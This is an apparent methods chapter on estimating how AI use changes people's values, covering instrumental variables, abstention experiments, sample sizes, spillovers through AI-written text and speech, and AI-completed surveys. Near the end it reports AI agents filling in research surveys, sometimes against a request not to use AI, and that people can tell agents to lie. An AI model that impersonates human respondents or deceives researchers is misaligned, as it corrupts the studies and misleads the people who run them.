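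## Instrumental variables from bans, rollouts and random encouragement

Even a long panel can't fully separate the effect of AI from the effect of whatever led someone to adopt it. Researchers can avoid that problem if a regulator's decision or a coin toss, rather than personal preference, determines whether some people use AI. Economists call such an influence an instrument. It has to change how many people use AI (relevance), be unrelated to the values they already held and to anything else that shapes those values (independence), and affect their values only through their AI use (exclusion).

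Suppose a regulator blocks chatbots in one of two otherwise identical regions. Without the ban, 50% of people use AI and self-direction averages 4.31. With the ban, 30% use AI and the average is 4.29. The Wald estimate, named after the statistician Abraham Wald, divides the difference in scores by the difference in use:

Wald estimate = (4.31 − 4.29) / (0.50 − 0.30) = 0.02 / 0.20 = 0.1

The ban changed AI use for only a fifth of people. If it lowered the average across everyone by 0.02, it must have lowered the average among that fifth by five times as much, or 0.10.

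Dividing by 0.20 also magnifies errors. If angry public debate about the ban lowered everyone's self-direction by another 0.01 points, the estimate would be 0.03 / 0.20 = 0.15.

### People whose use never changes

In 1996, the economists Joshua Angrist and Guido Imbens and the statistician Donald Rubin showed whose effect the Wald estimate measures. They sorted people by how they would respond to the instrument. In the example, the groups might look like this:

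| Group | Share | Average with the ban | Average without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI either way | 30% | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Use AI only if it is allowed | 20% | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Don't use AI either way | 50% | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Everyone | 100% | 4.29 | 4.31 |

The estimate of 0.1 is the effect on compliers, the people who use AI only if it is allowed. It could differ from the effect on all adopters, because the keenest users ignore the ban and AI may affect them more. It is still much better than simply comparing users with non-users in the region without the ban, which would give a gap of 0.62.

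Principled refusers don't use AI whether or not it is banned, so their scores enter both regional averages and cancel out. If the refusers' average in the third row were 5.0 instead of 4.0, both regional averages would rise by 0.5 and the estimate would still be 0.1. The method therefore doesn't estimate how AI would affect refusers, and it uses compliers who live under the ban as the baseline instead.

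The calculation also assumes that nobody starts using AI because of the ban. Suppose 25% of people stop, which lowers their scores by 0.1, while 5% start out of curiosity, which raises theirs by 0.3. Use falls by 20 percentage points, but the averages differ by only 0.025 − 0.015 = 0.01. The estimate is 0.01 / 0.20 = 0.05, which is smaller than the effect on either group.

The table gives a rough verdict on the main candidates.

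| Instrument | Changes AI use | Unrelated to values | Works only through AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's 2023 ban | Somewhat, for four weeks | Mostly | Doubtful |
| US school restrictions | Probably little | Partly | No |
| Broadband or a first computer | Yes | Rarely | No |
| Employer rollouts | Yes | Perhaps, within similar jobs | Sometimes |
| Browsing before ChatGPT | Slightly | Doubtful | Doubtful |
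| Rabbinic bans | Somewhat | No | No |
| Random offers of access or training | Depends on take-up | Yes | Mostly |
| Random payments to abstain | Strongly | Yes | Mostly |

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Italians lost access to ChatGPT on March 31, 2023, after the country's data protection authority objected to how OpenAI handled personal data. They regained it on April 28, according to *Unpopular Policies, Ineffective Bans* (2024). A privacy dispute with one company has little to do with how much Italians value tradition or pleasure, so the ban comes close to meeting the independence condition.

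It is less clear how much the ban reduced AI use. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, found that Italians quickly turned to tools to bypass it, such as virtual private networks. Programmers could keep using the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. But Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, in *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, used software that detects AI-written text and found that financial analysts in Italy used less AI during the ban. These analysts also issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts who covered the same companies.

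Kreitmeir and Raschky studied programmers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. The first version of their paper covered more than 8,000 people in Italy, Austria and France. Among those who belonged to an organization, Italians became about half as likely to release software in the first two business days of the ban, then recovered. The later version, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), covered over 36,000 people, added Spain and used different measures of output. The overall output of experienced programmers hardly changed, while less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two business days.

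The first version attributes the drop in releases largely to the time programmers spent getting around the ban. If that is right, the exclusion condition fails, because the ban would have lowered output even if losing ChatGPT made no difference. A study of values could have the same problem if weeks of news about privacy made Italians care more about security.

*Beyond Code* (2025), another study of software developers during the ban, points out that people who get around a ban dilute its apparent effect. If 40% of ChatGPT users got around the ban and researchers counted all users as cut off, an effect of 0.10 would look like 0.06. The Wald estimate corrects for this by dividing the apparent effect by the actual change in use, but researchers have to measure that change. These studies also measured work rather than values, and four weeks is a short time for a lasting goal to change.

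### School restrictions in New York and Los Angeles

Two American school systems have since imposed longer restrictions. In September 2026, New York City announced a one-year moratorium on students' use of generative AI through eighth grade. It covers about 600,000 children, two-thirds of the city's students (Gould, 2026, *NYC public schools to ban AI for teaching students below 9th grade*). Los Angeles disclosed a moratorium for all grades the same week, but it applies only to school devices (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *LAUSD adopts moratorium on student AI use*).

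Children can still use chatbots on their own phones and computers, so the restrictions may barely change their total use. In Los Angeles, only students aged 13 and over had been allowed to use AI at school the year before, according to CBS News' *LA Unified School District examines future of AI in education*, so the restrictions took away little permitted use from younger children.

Researchers might compare New York's eighth graders with its ninth graders, who are outside the moratorium. But ConsumerAffairs' *New York City is putting the brakes on AI* reports that the city's high school pilot programs will admit at most 50,000 students, about one in six by Gould's figures. Several of the programs limit use to 15 or 20 minutes a week. Ninth graders have also usually just changed schools, which could affect their values more than 15 minutes a week with an AI reading tutor.

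The Los Angeles decision surprised even members of the school board, because administrators had made it on their own authority. That helps researchers, since families could hardly have changed schools in anticipation. But the moratorium followed a parents' campaign and a unanimous vote to limit screen time, so families in Los Angeles may already have differed from families in districts without such a campaign.

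The biggest problem is that both cities changed several things at once. New York recommends limiting screen time to 30 minutes a day in grades three to five and 45 minutes in grades six to eight, according to The Korea Times' *AI banned for elementary, middle school students in NYC* (2026). Los Angeles removed school devices from its youngest students and blocked YouTube during the school day. If children in either city came to care more about the people around them, less screen time could be the reason.

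The same two districts had blocked ChatGPT in December 2022 and January 2023, and both were reconsidering within eight months (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*). Seattle, Baltimore and Oakland imposed similar bans. Those bans targeted one chatbot rather than screens in general, so it is clearer how they could have influenced students. But they were short, and a student with a phone could easily avoid them.

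### Access at home and at work

People can't use a chatbot without an internet connection, so broadband changes AI use. It also brings films, social networks, foreign news and online shopping, any of which might change a person's values. A free laptop has the same drawback. Internet companies also tend to build first where customers are richer and live closer together, so the timing of access is related to things that shape values.

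Employer rollouts are more promising because a company can give its staff a chatbot without changing much else in their lives. The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard studied chatbots at work using Danish surveys linked to administrative records. *The Politics of AI* (Bloom and Makridis, 2026) reports that they found almost no effect on earnings or hours in the first two years, although people's tasks changed. In a study of values, task changes caused by using the chatbot would count as part of AI's effect, but the exclusion condition would fail if managers reorganized everyone's work at the same time as the rollout.

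Employers who provide AI may also attract people with different values. Bloom and Makridis found that 27.8% of Democrats and 22.5% of Republicans in a Gallup panel of 17,369 US workers used AI at work at least weekly in late 2025. The gap disappeared after they adjusted for education, industry and occupation. Researchers therefore might reasonably compare an accounting firm that uses AI with one that doesn't, but they shouldn't compare a software company that uses AI with a building firm that doesn't. Party affiliation is only a rough guide to values, so researchers should also check that employees' values were similar before the rollout.

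Someone who dislikes AI might ignore a free subscription but use AI if a manager told them to, much as some of the Chinese painters adopted it under pressure. That person would be a complier for an employer's rollout and a never-user for the free subscription. The cleanest rollout to study would be at a company that had too few licenses and drew lots to decide which teams got them first.

### Predictors tied to people's values

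Blank and colleagues used households' browsing from before ChatGPT as an instrument for adopting it. They calculated the share of each household's browsing time from July 2021 to June 2022 that went to websites whose activities ChatGPT could largely take over or assist with. Wikipedia and the study site Quizlet scored high on this overlap, and Netflix and TikTok scored low. Households with a higher share were more likely to try ChatGPT.

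In a simple comparison, adopters spent more time on the kinds of websites ChatGPT could replace, perhaps because people adopted it when they had more to do. In the instrumental variable estimate, adoption appeared to shift browsing toward leisure instead.

This instrument is too weak and too closely related to the outcome to estimate AI's effect on values. A household one standard deviation above average on it was 1.4 percentage points more likely to have tried ChatGPT by December 2024. If, even without AI, its members' self-direction would have risen by 0.01 standard deviations more than other people's, the estimate would be off by 0.01 / 0.014 = 0.71 standard deviations.

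Blank and colleagues argue that, among households with similar demographics and a similar balance of productive and leisure browsing, the remaining differences reflect the particular tasks people do online. That is plausible when the outcome is browsing time but less so when it is value change, because someone who spends evenings reading Wikipedia is probably curious, and curiosity may affect how their values develop.

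Rabbinic bans are more clearly invalid instruments, because they follow from the values that researchers want to measure. A ruling against AI as a spiritual danger may also strengthen members' concern for tradition, even among those who never intended to use a chatbot.

### Random offers of access or training

Researchers can create their own instrument by randomly offering some non-adopters a paid subscription, a training course or both. The offer is unrelated to people's values because it is random, and the Wald estimate accounts for those who decline.

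Giving people a free AI subscription may not be enough to get them to use it. The first version of Kreitmeir and Raschky's paper describes an experiment in which Chen and Yang randomly gave Chinese internet users tools to bypass censorship. Access alone didn't increase demand for uncensored information. When the researchers also encouraged participants to use that access, they became better informed and their political beliefs changed.

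Stronger encouragement can itself change people's values. A lonely 75-year-old who attends a weekly class on chatbots also meets new people, which might increase their concern for others whether or not they ever use AI. Researchers could offer the control group an equally sociable class on another subject, such as photography.

Training would mainly recruit excluded non-adopters who have a device but lack the skill to use AI. In the Italian survey, most people in this group were open to help. Payments might recruit some of the uninterested. Refusers would mostly decline, so the estimate would again leave them out.

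*Does AI Use Make People More Conservative or More Progressive?* proposes a six-month trial measuring political attitudes in 600 to 900 adults, who would get an ordinary chatbot, one told to present several perspectives, or no access through the study. The proposal assumes that some people won't use the chatbot they receive and that some of the control group will use another. With 300 people in each group and a 50-point difference in use, the trial could reliably detect only effects of about 0.33 standard deviations or more, assuming that attitude scores before and after correlate at 0.7.

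### Paying people to give up Facebook

The best model for a study of abstention is the experiment in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024). The researchers recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent more than 15 minutes a day on the platform. They paid a random 27% of the users on each platform $150 to deactivate their accounts for the six weeks before the US presidential election. They paid the rest $25 to deactivate for one week, so that the two payment groups differed mainly in how long they stayed away.

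Most people who accepted the $150 to stay off Facebook or Instagram complied. During the five weeks when only they were supposed to stay off, their daily usage rate was about 83% lower than the control group's. Allcott and colleagues used random assignment as an instrument for actual use to estimate the effect on people who quit because of the payment.

| Outcome | Effect of leaving Facebook | Effect of leaving Instagram |
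|---|---|---|
| Dislike of the other party (affective polarization) | −0.031 | −0.030 |
| Disagreement between parties on issues | No significant effect; ±0.04 ruled out | No significant effect; ±0.04 ruled out |
| Belief that the election was legitimate | No significant effect; ±0.04 ruled out | No significant effect; ±0.04 ruled out |
| Political participation, mostly online | −0.167 | −0.090 |

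The figures are in standard deviations. Neither effect on affective polarization was statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes tested. People were less politically active online, but their political attitudes did not clearly change.

In an earlier experiment, leaving Facebook had a larger effect, reducing polarization on issues by 0.10 standard deviations. The experiment had 2,844 participants and asked people to leave Facebook for about a month before the 2018 midterm elections, according to NDTV's *36,000 people quit social media for six weeks*. Allcott and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because people hear about politics everywhere during a presidential election, so leaving Facebook makes less difference, or because the two studies asked about different issues. The results of a single abstention experiment on AI could likewise depend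 on when it took place and which values it measured.

A planned experiment may show whether such results hold outside the United States. *Testing the causal impact of social media reduction around the globe* describes a two-week trial with more than 8,000 people in 23 countries. The trial would measure both well-being and attitudes between social groups.

It would be harder to check whether people abstained from AI. Allcott and colleagues worked with Meta, which owns both platforms and could deactivate accounts and record logins. Someone who gives up ChatGPT can open Claude or Gemini, or read an AI-written answer at the top of a search page. Researchers would have to pay people to give up every assistant and would probably need tracking software to see whether they did.

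### Why six weeks may not undo several years

Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, explains why small effects of quitting don't show that years of use had small effects. To find out what two years of social media do to a 16-year-old, researchers would compare these histories:

- 14 years without social media, then two years with it
- 16 years without it

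A typical experiment instead compares these:

- 14 years without social media, then two years and three weeks with it
- 14 years without it, two years with it, then three weeks without it

Felton gives the example of a girl who has learned from social media to compare herself constantly with others. She may keep doing so long after she deletes her account. Similarly, an adopter who has come to care more about achievement after years of AI-assisted work could stay ambitious during a few weeks without it.

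Suppose years of AI use have raised a value by 0.10 standard deviations, and a fifth of that increase fades during each year of abstention. Six weeks of abstention would remove only about 0.0025 standard deviations, so an experiment of that length would almost certainly detect no effect. A newspaper might then wrongly report that AI doesn't change people's values.

Stopping could also have temporary effects. People might feel more independent because they have just completed a challenge, or care more about achievement because their work has become harder. These effects would be little evidence of how their values would have developed if they had never used AI. Felton also notes that a person who quits alone still lives among people who haven't.

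### Who agrees to abstain

Meta invited 10.6 million people to the Facebook experiment. Of these, 673,388 clicked on the invitation, 52,821 agreed to take part and were willing to deactivate, and 19,857 (fewer than one in 500 of those invited) met the remaining conditions for the main analysis. Participants were more liberal and more interested in civic life than other users. Weighting can correct for those differences, but not for an unmeasured willingness to live without Facebook.

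This kind of selection leaves the comparison within the experiment unbiased, because random assignment happens after people agree, but it limits who the result describes. An offer of $150 might persuade someone who uses a chatbot for recipes to give it up, but not a programmer who needs it at work or a person who confides in it every night. If AI has most changed the people who would refuse, an abstention experiment would miss the largest effects.

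An experiment that pays users to stop using AI can't include non-adopters, since they have nothing to give up. Its participants therefore differ from those in an experiment that offers non-users a subscription, and the two effects needn't be equal and opposite.

### How many people a study of values would need

Low take-up makes an estimate less precise because researchers divide both the difference in scores and its uncertainty by the change in use. If an offer raises AI use by 20 points instead of 100, the uncertainty is five times as large, and a study needs 25 times as many people to compensate. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect, the number needed in each group is:

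people per group = 15.7 × (1 − r²) / (effect × change in use)²

Here, r is the correlation between people's scores before and after, and the effect is in standard deviations. The table assumes r = 0.7, two groups of equal size and no dropout.

| Difference in AI use between groups | To detect an effect of 0.10 | To detect an effect of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 83 points, as when people left Facebook | 1,200 per group | 29,000 per group |
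| 50 points | 3,200 per group | 80,000 per group |
| 20 points | 20,000 per group | 500,000 per group |
| 10 points | 80,000 per group | 2 million per group |

An abstention experiment creates a large difference in AI use, but its effect on values is probably small because it lasts only weeks. Detecting an effect of 0.02 would take about 58,000 participants. If people responded to invitations as rarely as Facebook users did, researchers would have to invite about 31 million. Paying participants at the same rates as the Facebook users would cost nearly $8 million.

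Offering AI to non-adopters has the opposite problem. The effect could grow over several years, but the difference in use would probably shrink as the control group started using AI too. If an offer raised use by 20 percentage points at first but the difference fell to 10 points after three years, a study that initially needed 20,000 people in each group would then need 80,000 to detect an effect of the same size.

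Researchers could reduce these numbers by offering places only to people who say they would use AI if somebody taught them. If 60% of those who got the offer then used AI, compared with 10% of the control group, 3,200 people in each group would be enough to detect an effect of 0.10. The study would have to begin soon, while many such people still don't use AI, and its result would apply to people who want to learn.

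## How AI reaches people who do not use it

People who never open a chatbot still read web pages, listen to colleagues and follow the news, and some of what they read and hear now comes from AI. A control group of non-adopters is less exposed to AI than adopters are, but it is still exposed, so comparing the two groups can measure only the effect of greater exposure, not the total effect of AI.

### The assumption of no interference

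Most of the calculations so far have assumed no interference, meaning that a person's score depends on their own AI use and not on anyone else's. This is reasonable for headache pills, since one person's pill doesn't cure another's headache, but much less so for values, which people learn from parents, teachers and friends. If months of chatbot use make a teenager care more about achievement, a younger brother who has never used a chatbot may come to care more about it too.

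Without this assumption, a potential outcome depends on two things, a person's own use and the share of other people who use AI. Suppose 60% of people are adopters. Y(1, 0.6) is an adopter's score today, Y(0, 0.6) is the score the same person would have today as a non-adopter, and Y(0, 0) is the score that person would have if nobody used AI. Then:

total effect = { Y(1, 0.6) − Y(0, 0.6) } + { Y(0, 0.6) − Y(0, 0) }

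The first bracket is the effect of the person's own use of AI, and the second is the effect of everyone else's use. Even without selection bias, a comparison with today's non-adopters can estimate only the first.

Suppose AI has raised adopters' scores by 0.10 points in total. The gap it creates depends on how far non-adopters have moved as well:

| Non-adopters' shift as a share of adopters' | Adopters' shift | Non-adopters' shift | Gap |
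|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 60% | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| 100% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| −50% | 0.10 | −0.05 | 0.15 |

If non-adopters undergo 60% of the shift that adopters do, comparing the two groups shows only 40% of it. Reliably detecting a gap of 0.04 standard deviations would also require about 9,800 people in each group, compared with about 1,570 for a gap of 0.10. In the third row, researchers would find no difference because both groups had shifted by the same amount. In the last row, non-adopters have reacted against AI, so the gap overstates how much adopters changed.

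Dividing the gap between adopters and non-adopters by the share of the shift that non-adopters did not undergo would give the total effect, but no study appears to have measured that share for values. A gap of 0.04 would mean a total effect of 0.057 if non-adopters underwent 30% of the shift, 0.10 (0.04 / 0.4) if they underwent 60%, and 0.20 if they underwent 80%.

### AI-written text and its readers

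Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, ran 10,000 English-language web pages from July 2026 through AI-detection software. One in ten showed significant signs that AI had written or edited them. The software also flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, so false alarms probably explain little of the one-in-ten result. The share was 35% among pages published since ChatGPT's release, but Pew Research Center could date only 10% to 15% of pages.

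Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimated the share at about 24% in August 2026. They covered every language and corrected for pages that detectors wrongly flag or miss. Including more languages can't explain the higher figure, since they found more AI text in English than in other languages. The corrections and the exclusion of pages with very little text may each explain part of it.

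Neither figure measures how much of what people read is AI text. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 11.6% of pages on the web's most central sites contain AI text, compared with 27.5% on the least central ones, such as small-business sites. A non-adopter who mostly reads large, well-known sites probably sees less AI text than the overall figure suggests.

AI text also differs in content from what people write. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) found that websites with AI text were 33% more similar to each other in meaning than other websites were, and about twice as positive in tone. It found no significant evidence that the spread of AI text had made the web less accurate.

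The best evidence that AI-written text affects its readers comes from *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026). British adults wrote paragraphs about political proposals, then received AI-written versions that they could edit. They edited only 23% of these and preferred the AI version to their own 63% of the time. The AI versions made the writers seem more confident (by 7.8 points out of 100) and more extreme (by 4.5) to readers who didn't know that AI was involved.

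In a later experiment, 7,996 readers rated their agreement with proposals before and after reading a paragraph about each. AI-assisted paragraphs shifted their ratings 1.41 points more on a 100-point scale than human-written ones did. The difference was 2.87 points where AI had most changed how the writer came across, and close to zero where it had changed little. People can be influenced this way without ever using AI. However, the experiment measured opinions immediately after reading, so it doesn't show a lasting change in values.

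### Opinions that pass through AI

AI can also alter opinions as they pass from one person to another. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, asked language models to improve social media posts while preserving their meaning. The models tended to tilt the posts, for example in favor of feminism and against atheism.

The researchers then simulated how these tilts might spread. In their model, people repeatedly update their opinions:

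next opinion = λ × original opinion + (1 − λ) × average opinion their contacts seem to hold

When people use AI to edit their posts, their contacts see a slanted version of what they think. The contacts' own opinions shift slightly, and they pass the slant on to others. In simulations using a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users, in which 60% of users adopted AI, the average opinion on abortion moved up to 8.9 times as much as a single round of AI editing would have moved it.

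In this model, using AI changes what people post, but their beliefs change only through their contacts. Because the simulation chose adopters at random, non-adopters' beliefs should shift about as far as adopters' do. A survey comparing the two groups would then find almost no difference, however far the whole network had moved. Real people may be more stubborn than simulated ones, but the model shows how the third row of the table could arise.

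The evidence from real discussions is weaker. Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, analyzed 6.9 million posts and comments from Reddit's largest political forum. They compared the three months before and after ChatGPT's release with the same months a year earlier, and used word choice to score political slant from −1 (liberal) to 1 (conservative). They conclude that the release moved liberal users 0.003 points further left and conservative users about the same distance right, while comments became less toxic.

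Regression to the mean could also explain much of their result. Around ChatGPT's release, liberal authors' comments moved left by only 0.0001, and conservative authors' comments moved 0.0003 toward the middle. Almost all of the apparent polarization comes from the comparison year, when both groups moved 0.0029 toward the middle. The researchers had classified authors by what they wrote from June through November 2021, which includes the comparison year's "before" months but not its "after" months. Authors who looked unusually liberal or conservative in those months would tend to look more moderate afterwards.

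Even if ChatGPT polarized the Reddit forum, some of the change would have come from comments that AI wrote. Wang and colleagues found that the shift came mainly from previously inactive authors whose language suggested they were using ChatGPT. Such comments would change what non-adopters read, but they wouldn't show that non-adopters' own opinions had changed.

### AI's favorite words in human speech

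Speech is better evidence than writing that people have absorbed something from AI, because nobody can paste a chatbot's words into an unscripted conversation. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) now covers 824,634 podcast episodes up to April 2026. The researchers estimated how common each word that ChatGPT favors would have been without ChatGPT, using words whose popularity had followed a similar path before its release. In science and technology podcasts, "delve" was about 44% more common than expected 13 to 18 months after the release. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favored most, 28 became more common.

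Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, found a moderate rise in AI-associated words across 22 million words of podcast conversation, while the synonyms of those words hardly changed. They leave open whether AI caused the rise. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) found a similar pattern in news writing. AI-associated words became 15.1% more common on average between 2020–21 and 2023–24, while comparable words became 4.5% less common, though some journalists may have used AI to write their articles.

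An experiment by Yakura and colleagues makes it more plausible that AI changes how people speak. In a picture-guessing game, 496 people chatted with an AI that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" rather than "cup". When they later described new pictures aloud, they used the AI's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%. Only 15 had noticed anything odd about the AI's vocabulary.

Many podcast speakers probably use chatbots themselves, so these studies don't isolate AI's effect on people who don't use it. A change in vocabulary, such as saying "delve" more often, is also very different from a change in values, such as caring more about achievement. Still, the findings suggest that people can pick up habits from AI without realizing it and pass them on to others.

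### AI use that people don't notice

Some people use AI without realizing it and tell surveys that they don't. Tsirtsis and colleagues point out that YouTube has produced AI summaries of videos, and that X has a button for getting an explanation of a post from its chatbot, Grok. Search engines also show AI-written answers above their results. Someone who reads these every day can honestly answer "no" when Pew asks about chatbots. Religious filters don't reliably block AI either.

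These features can favor one side of a political issue. Tsirtsis and colleagues used X's published instructions to have Grok explain 78 posts about abortion. Most of its claims about anti-abortion posts supported the post, compared with 35% of its claims about posts in favor of abortion rights. The researchers traced the difference to one instruction telling Grok to challenge "mainstream narratives". A company could therefore edit one instruction and change what millions of people counted as non-adopters read.

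### People who react against AI

Exposure can also make people speak less like AI. Use of "delve" rose for about 18 months, then fell below the level expected without ChatGPT, by 15% in science and technology podcasts and by 35% in a sample covering all topics. Yakura and colleagues suggest that speakers began avoiding the word once it became known as a sign of AI writing. However, newer versions of ChatGPT use it less than people do, so speakers might still be imitating the chatbot.

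Non-adopters may have more reason than adopters to react to AI's spread by caring more about thinking for themselves. In a survey by Dolezal and colleagues, 88% of people who rarely or never used AI and had a view either way agreed with statements about AI text harming the web, compared with 76% of frequent users. If non-adopters see AI everywhere and react this way, they no longer show what their values would have been without it. Suppose AI lowers adopters' self-direction by 0.05 points and the reaction raises non-adopters' by 0.05. The gap would be 0.10, and a researcher who attributed all of it to changes in adopters would estimate twice the true effect.

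### How indirect exposure affects each design

Matching can reduce selection bias while increasing the comparison group's indirect exposure to AI. The closest match for a young accountant who uses AI is probably another young accountant who doesn't, but whose colleagues and friends use it all day. A retired farmer has less indirect exposure but is a much worse match. Better matching may therefore shrink the gap in value change between the groups both by reducing selection bias and by increasing indirect exposure, and researchers can't tell how much each contributed. Sensitivity analysis for unmeasured confounders doesn't address this, because indirect exposure would bias the comparison even if the two groups had started out identical.

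In a panel, indirect exposure can make a lasting effect seem to fade. Suppose AI had raised adopters' scores by 0.10 in both 2024 and 2026, while indirect exposure had raised non-adopters' scores by 0.02 in 2024 and 0.06 in 2026. The gap would fall from 0.08 to 0.04 even though adopters had not changed back. Late adopters' values before they start using AI are also a poor baseline, since AI may already have influenced them indirectly. The placebo tests that use values from before ChatGPT avoid this problem.

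With an instrument, AI's influence on people who don't use it can instead make the estimate too large. In the earlier example of a regional ban, 50% of people never use AI, and the estimated effect on people who use it only if it is allowed was 0.1. Suppose the never-users score 0.01 points higher in the region without the ban because they live among more AI users. The regional difference rises from 0.02 to 0.025, and the estimate rises from 0.1 to 0.025 / 0.20 = 0.125. The calculation wrongly counts the never-users' change as part of the effect on people who use AI only if it is allowed.

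Randomly assigning individuals to use AI doesn't solve the problem. If half the staff of an office get a chatbot, the other half will hear about it from them. The trial gives a useful estimate of what a person's own use adds when colleagues already use AI, but it doesn't measure AI's effect on the office as a whole.

### Survey answers written by AI

People can also have AI fill in the questionnaire, so that an apparent change in values is a difference between their own answers and a model's. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, surveyed 250 Americans about drones and privacy and recorded their typing, copying and pasting. They suspected AI use if someone copied text from the survey and pasted in text from elsewhere, pasted an answer to every open question, or admitted using AI. By these tests, 8% of respondents to the basic survey had used AI on Prolific, a recruitment site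 popular with academics, compared with 83.7% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk.

Suspected AI users differed from other respondents on six of nine multiple-choice questions about their experiences and opinions. For example, they were more comfortable with drones filming them in private spaces such as bedrooms. Xu and Malkin couldn't tell whether AI had chosen these answers or people had clicked carelessly, and they couldn't confirm who had used AI.

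Even the Prolific figure could matter for research on values. Suppose AI fills in 8% of adopters' questionnaires, and its answers score one point higher on universalism than the adopters' own answers would have. The adopters' average would rise by 0.08 points even though nobody's values had changed. In a panel study, this would look like a change since 2021, when members had no chatbot to fill in their questionnaires.

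Pasting is easiest to detect in written answers, but Schwartz's questionnaire has only boxes to tick. Xu and Malkin recommend adding open questions. When they asked whom people would like to have dinner with, 16 of 46 suspected AI users named a scientist or technologist, but only one of the other respondents did. They also recommend asking people not to use AI, and asking at the end whether they did.

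Such questions may help with AI agents that complete surveys on their own. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin told three agents to fill in the basic survey ten times each. Perplexity finished every time, Claude five times and Gemini never. When the survey included a request not to use AI, Claude refused in all 30 attempts, across several prompts, and Perplexity finished seven. The agents that finished usually disclosed that they were AI. Newer agents may behave differently, and people can tell them to lie.

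### Partial remedies

Surveys can grade exposure instead of dividing people into users and non-users. Besides their own use, people could report how many of their close contacts use AI, how often someone passes on a chatbot's answer, and whether they read AI summaries. Researchers could then fit a simple model:

score = baseline + 0.04 × own use + 0.10 × share of contacts who use AI

With these invented numbers, an adopter with 60% of contacts using AI has moved by 0.04 + 0.06 = 0.10 points, as in the table. The model also gives an estimate for a person with no exposure, although hardly anyone like that may exist. This estimate is still subject to selection bias because people choose their friends, and someone whose friends all avoid AI may have had different values to begin with.

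To supplement people's memories of indirect contact with AI, researchers could, with permission, check which sites non-adopters visit and estimate how much AI text they see. By Visokay and colleagues' figures, someone who reads 80% of their pages on the most central sites and 20% on the least central would find AI text on about 15% of them (0.8 × 11.6% + 0.2 × 27.5%). This estimate would not measure the text's influence, and it would miss indirect contact through conversations.

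Researchers can also test for indirect effects experimentally. In an experiment described in *Directional AI Advice* (2026), researchers gave some patients access to a chatbot, then checked whether their doctors treated other patients differently. They found no such effect. This is evidence that AI's influence does not always spread, though values are much less likely to spread through a doctor's appointment than through a friendship or a marriage.

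To measure the indirect effect on values, researchers could give a chatbot to a random 80% of staff in half of a company's offices, chosen at random, and to a random 20% in the other half. They would then compare the values of staff without a chatbot in the two groups of offices. Under the model above, the difference would be 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.06 points.

Such a trial would need many offices, because people in the same office resemble each other. If 5% of the variation in scores lies between offices, as in the earlier example of religious communities, each office adds at most 20 people to the effective sample size, however many staff it has. Assuming a standard deviation of one point, detecting a difference of 0.06 would take at least 220 offices of each kind. Surveying staff beforehand would reduce that number. But people in every office would still read the same websites and watch the same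 news, so comparing offices can't detect any change in values that AI causes everywhere at once.
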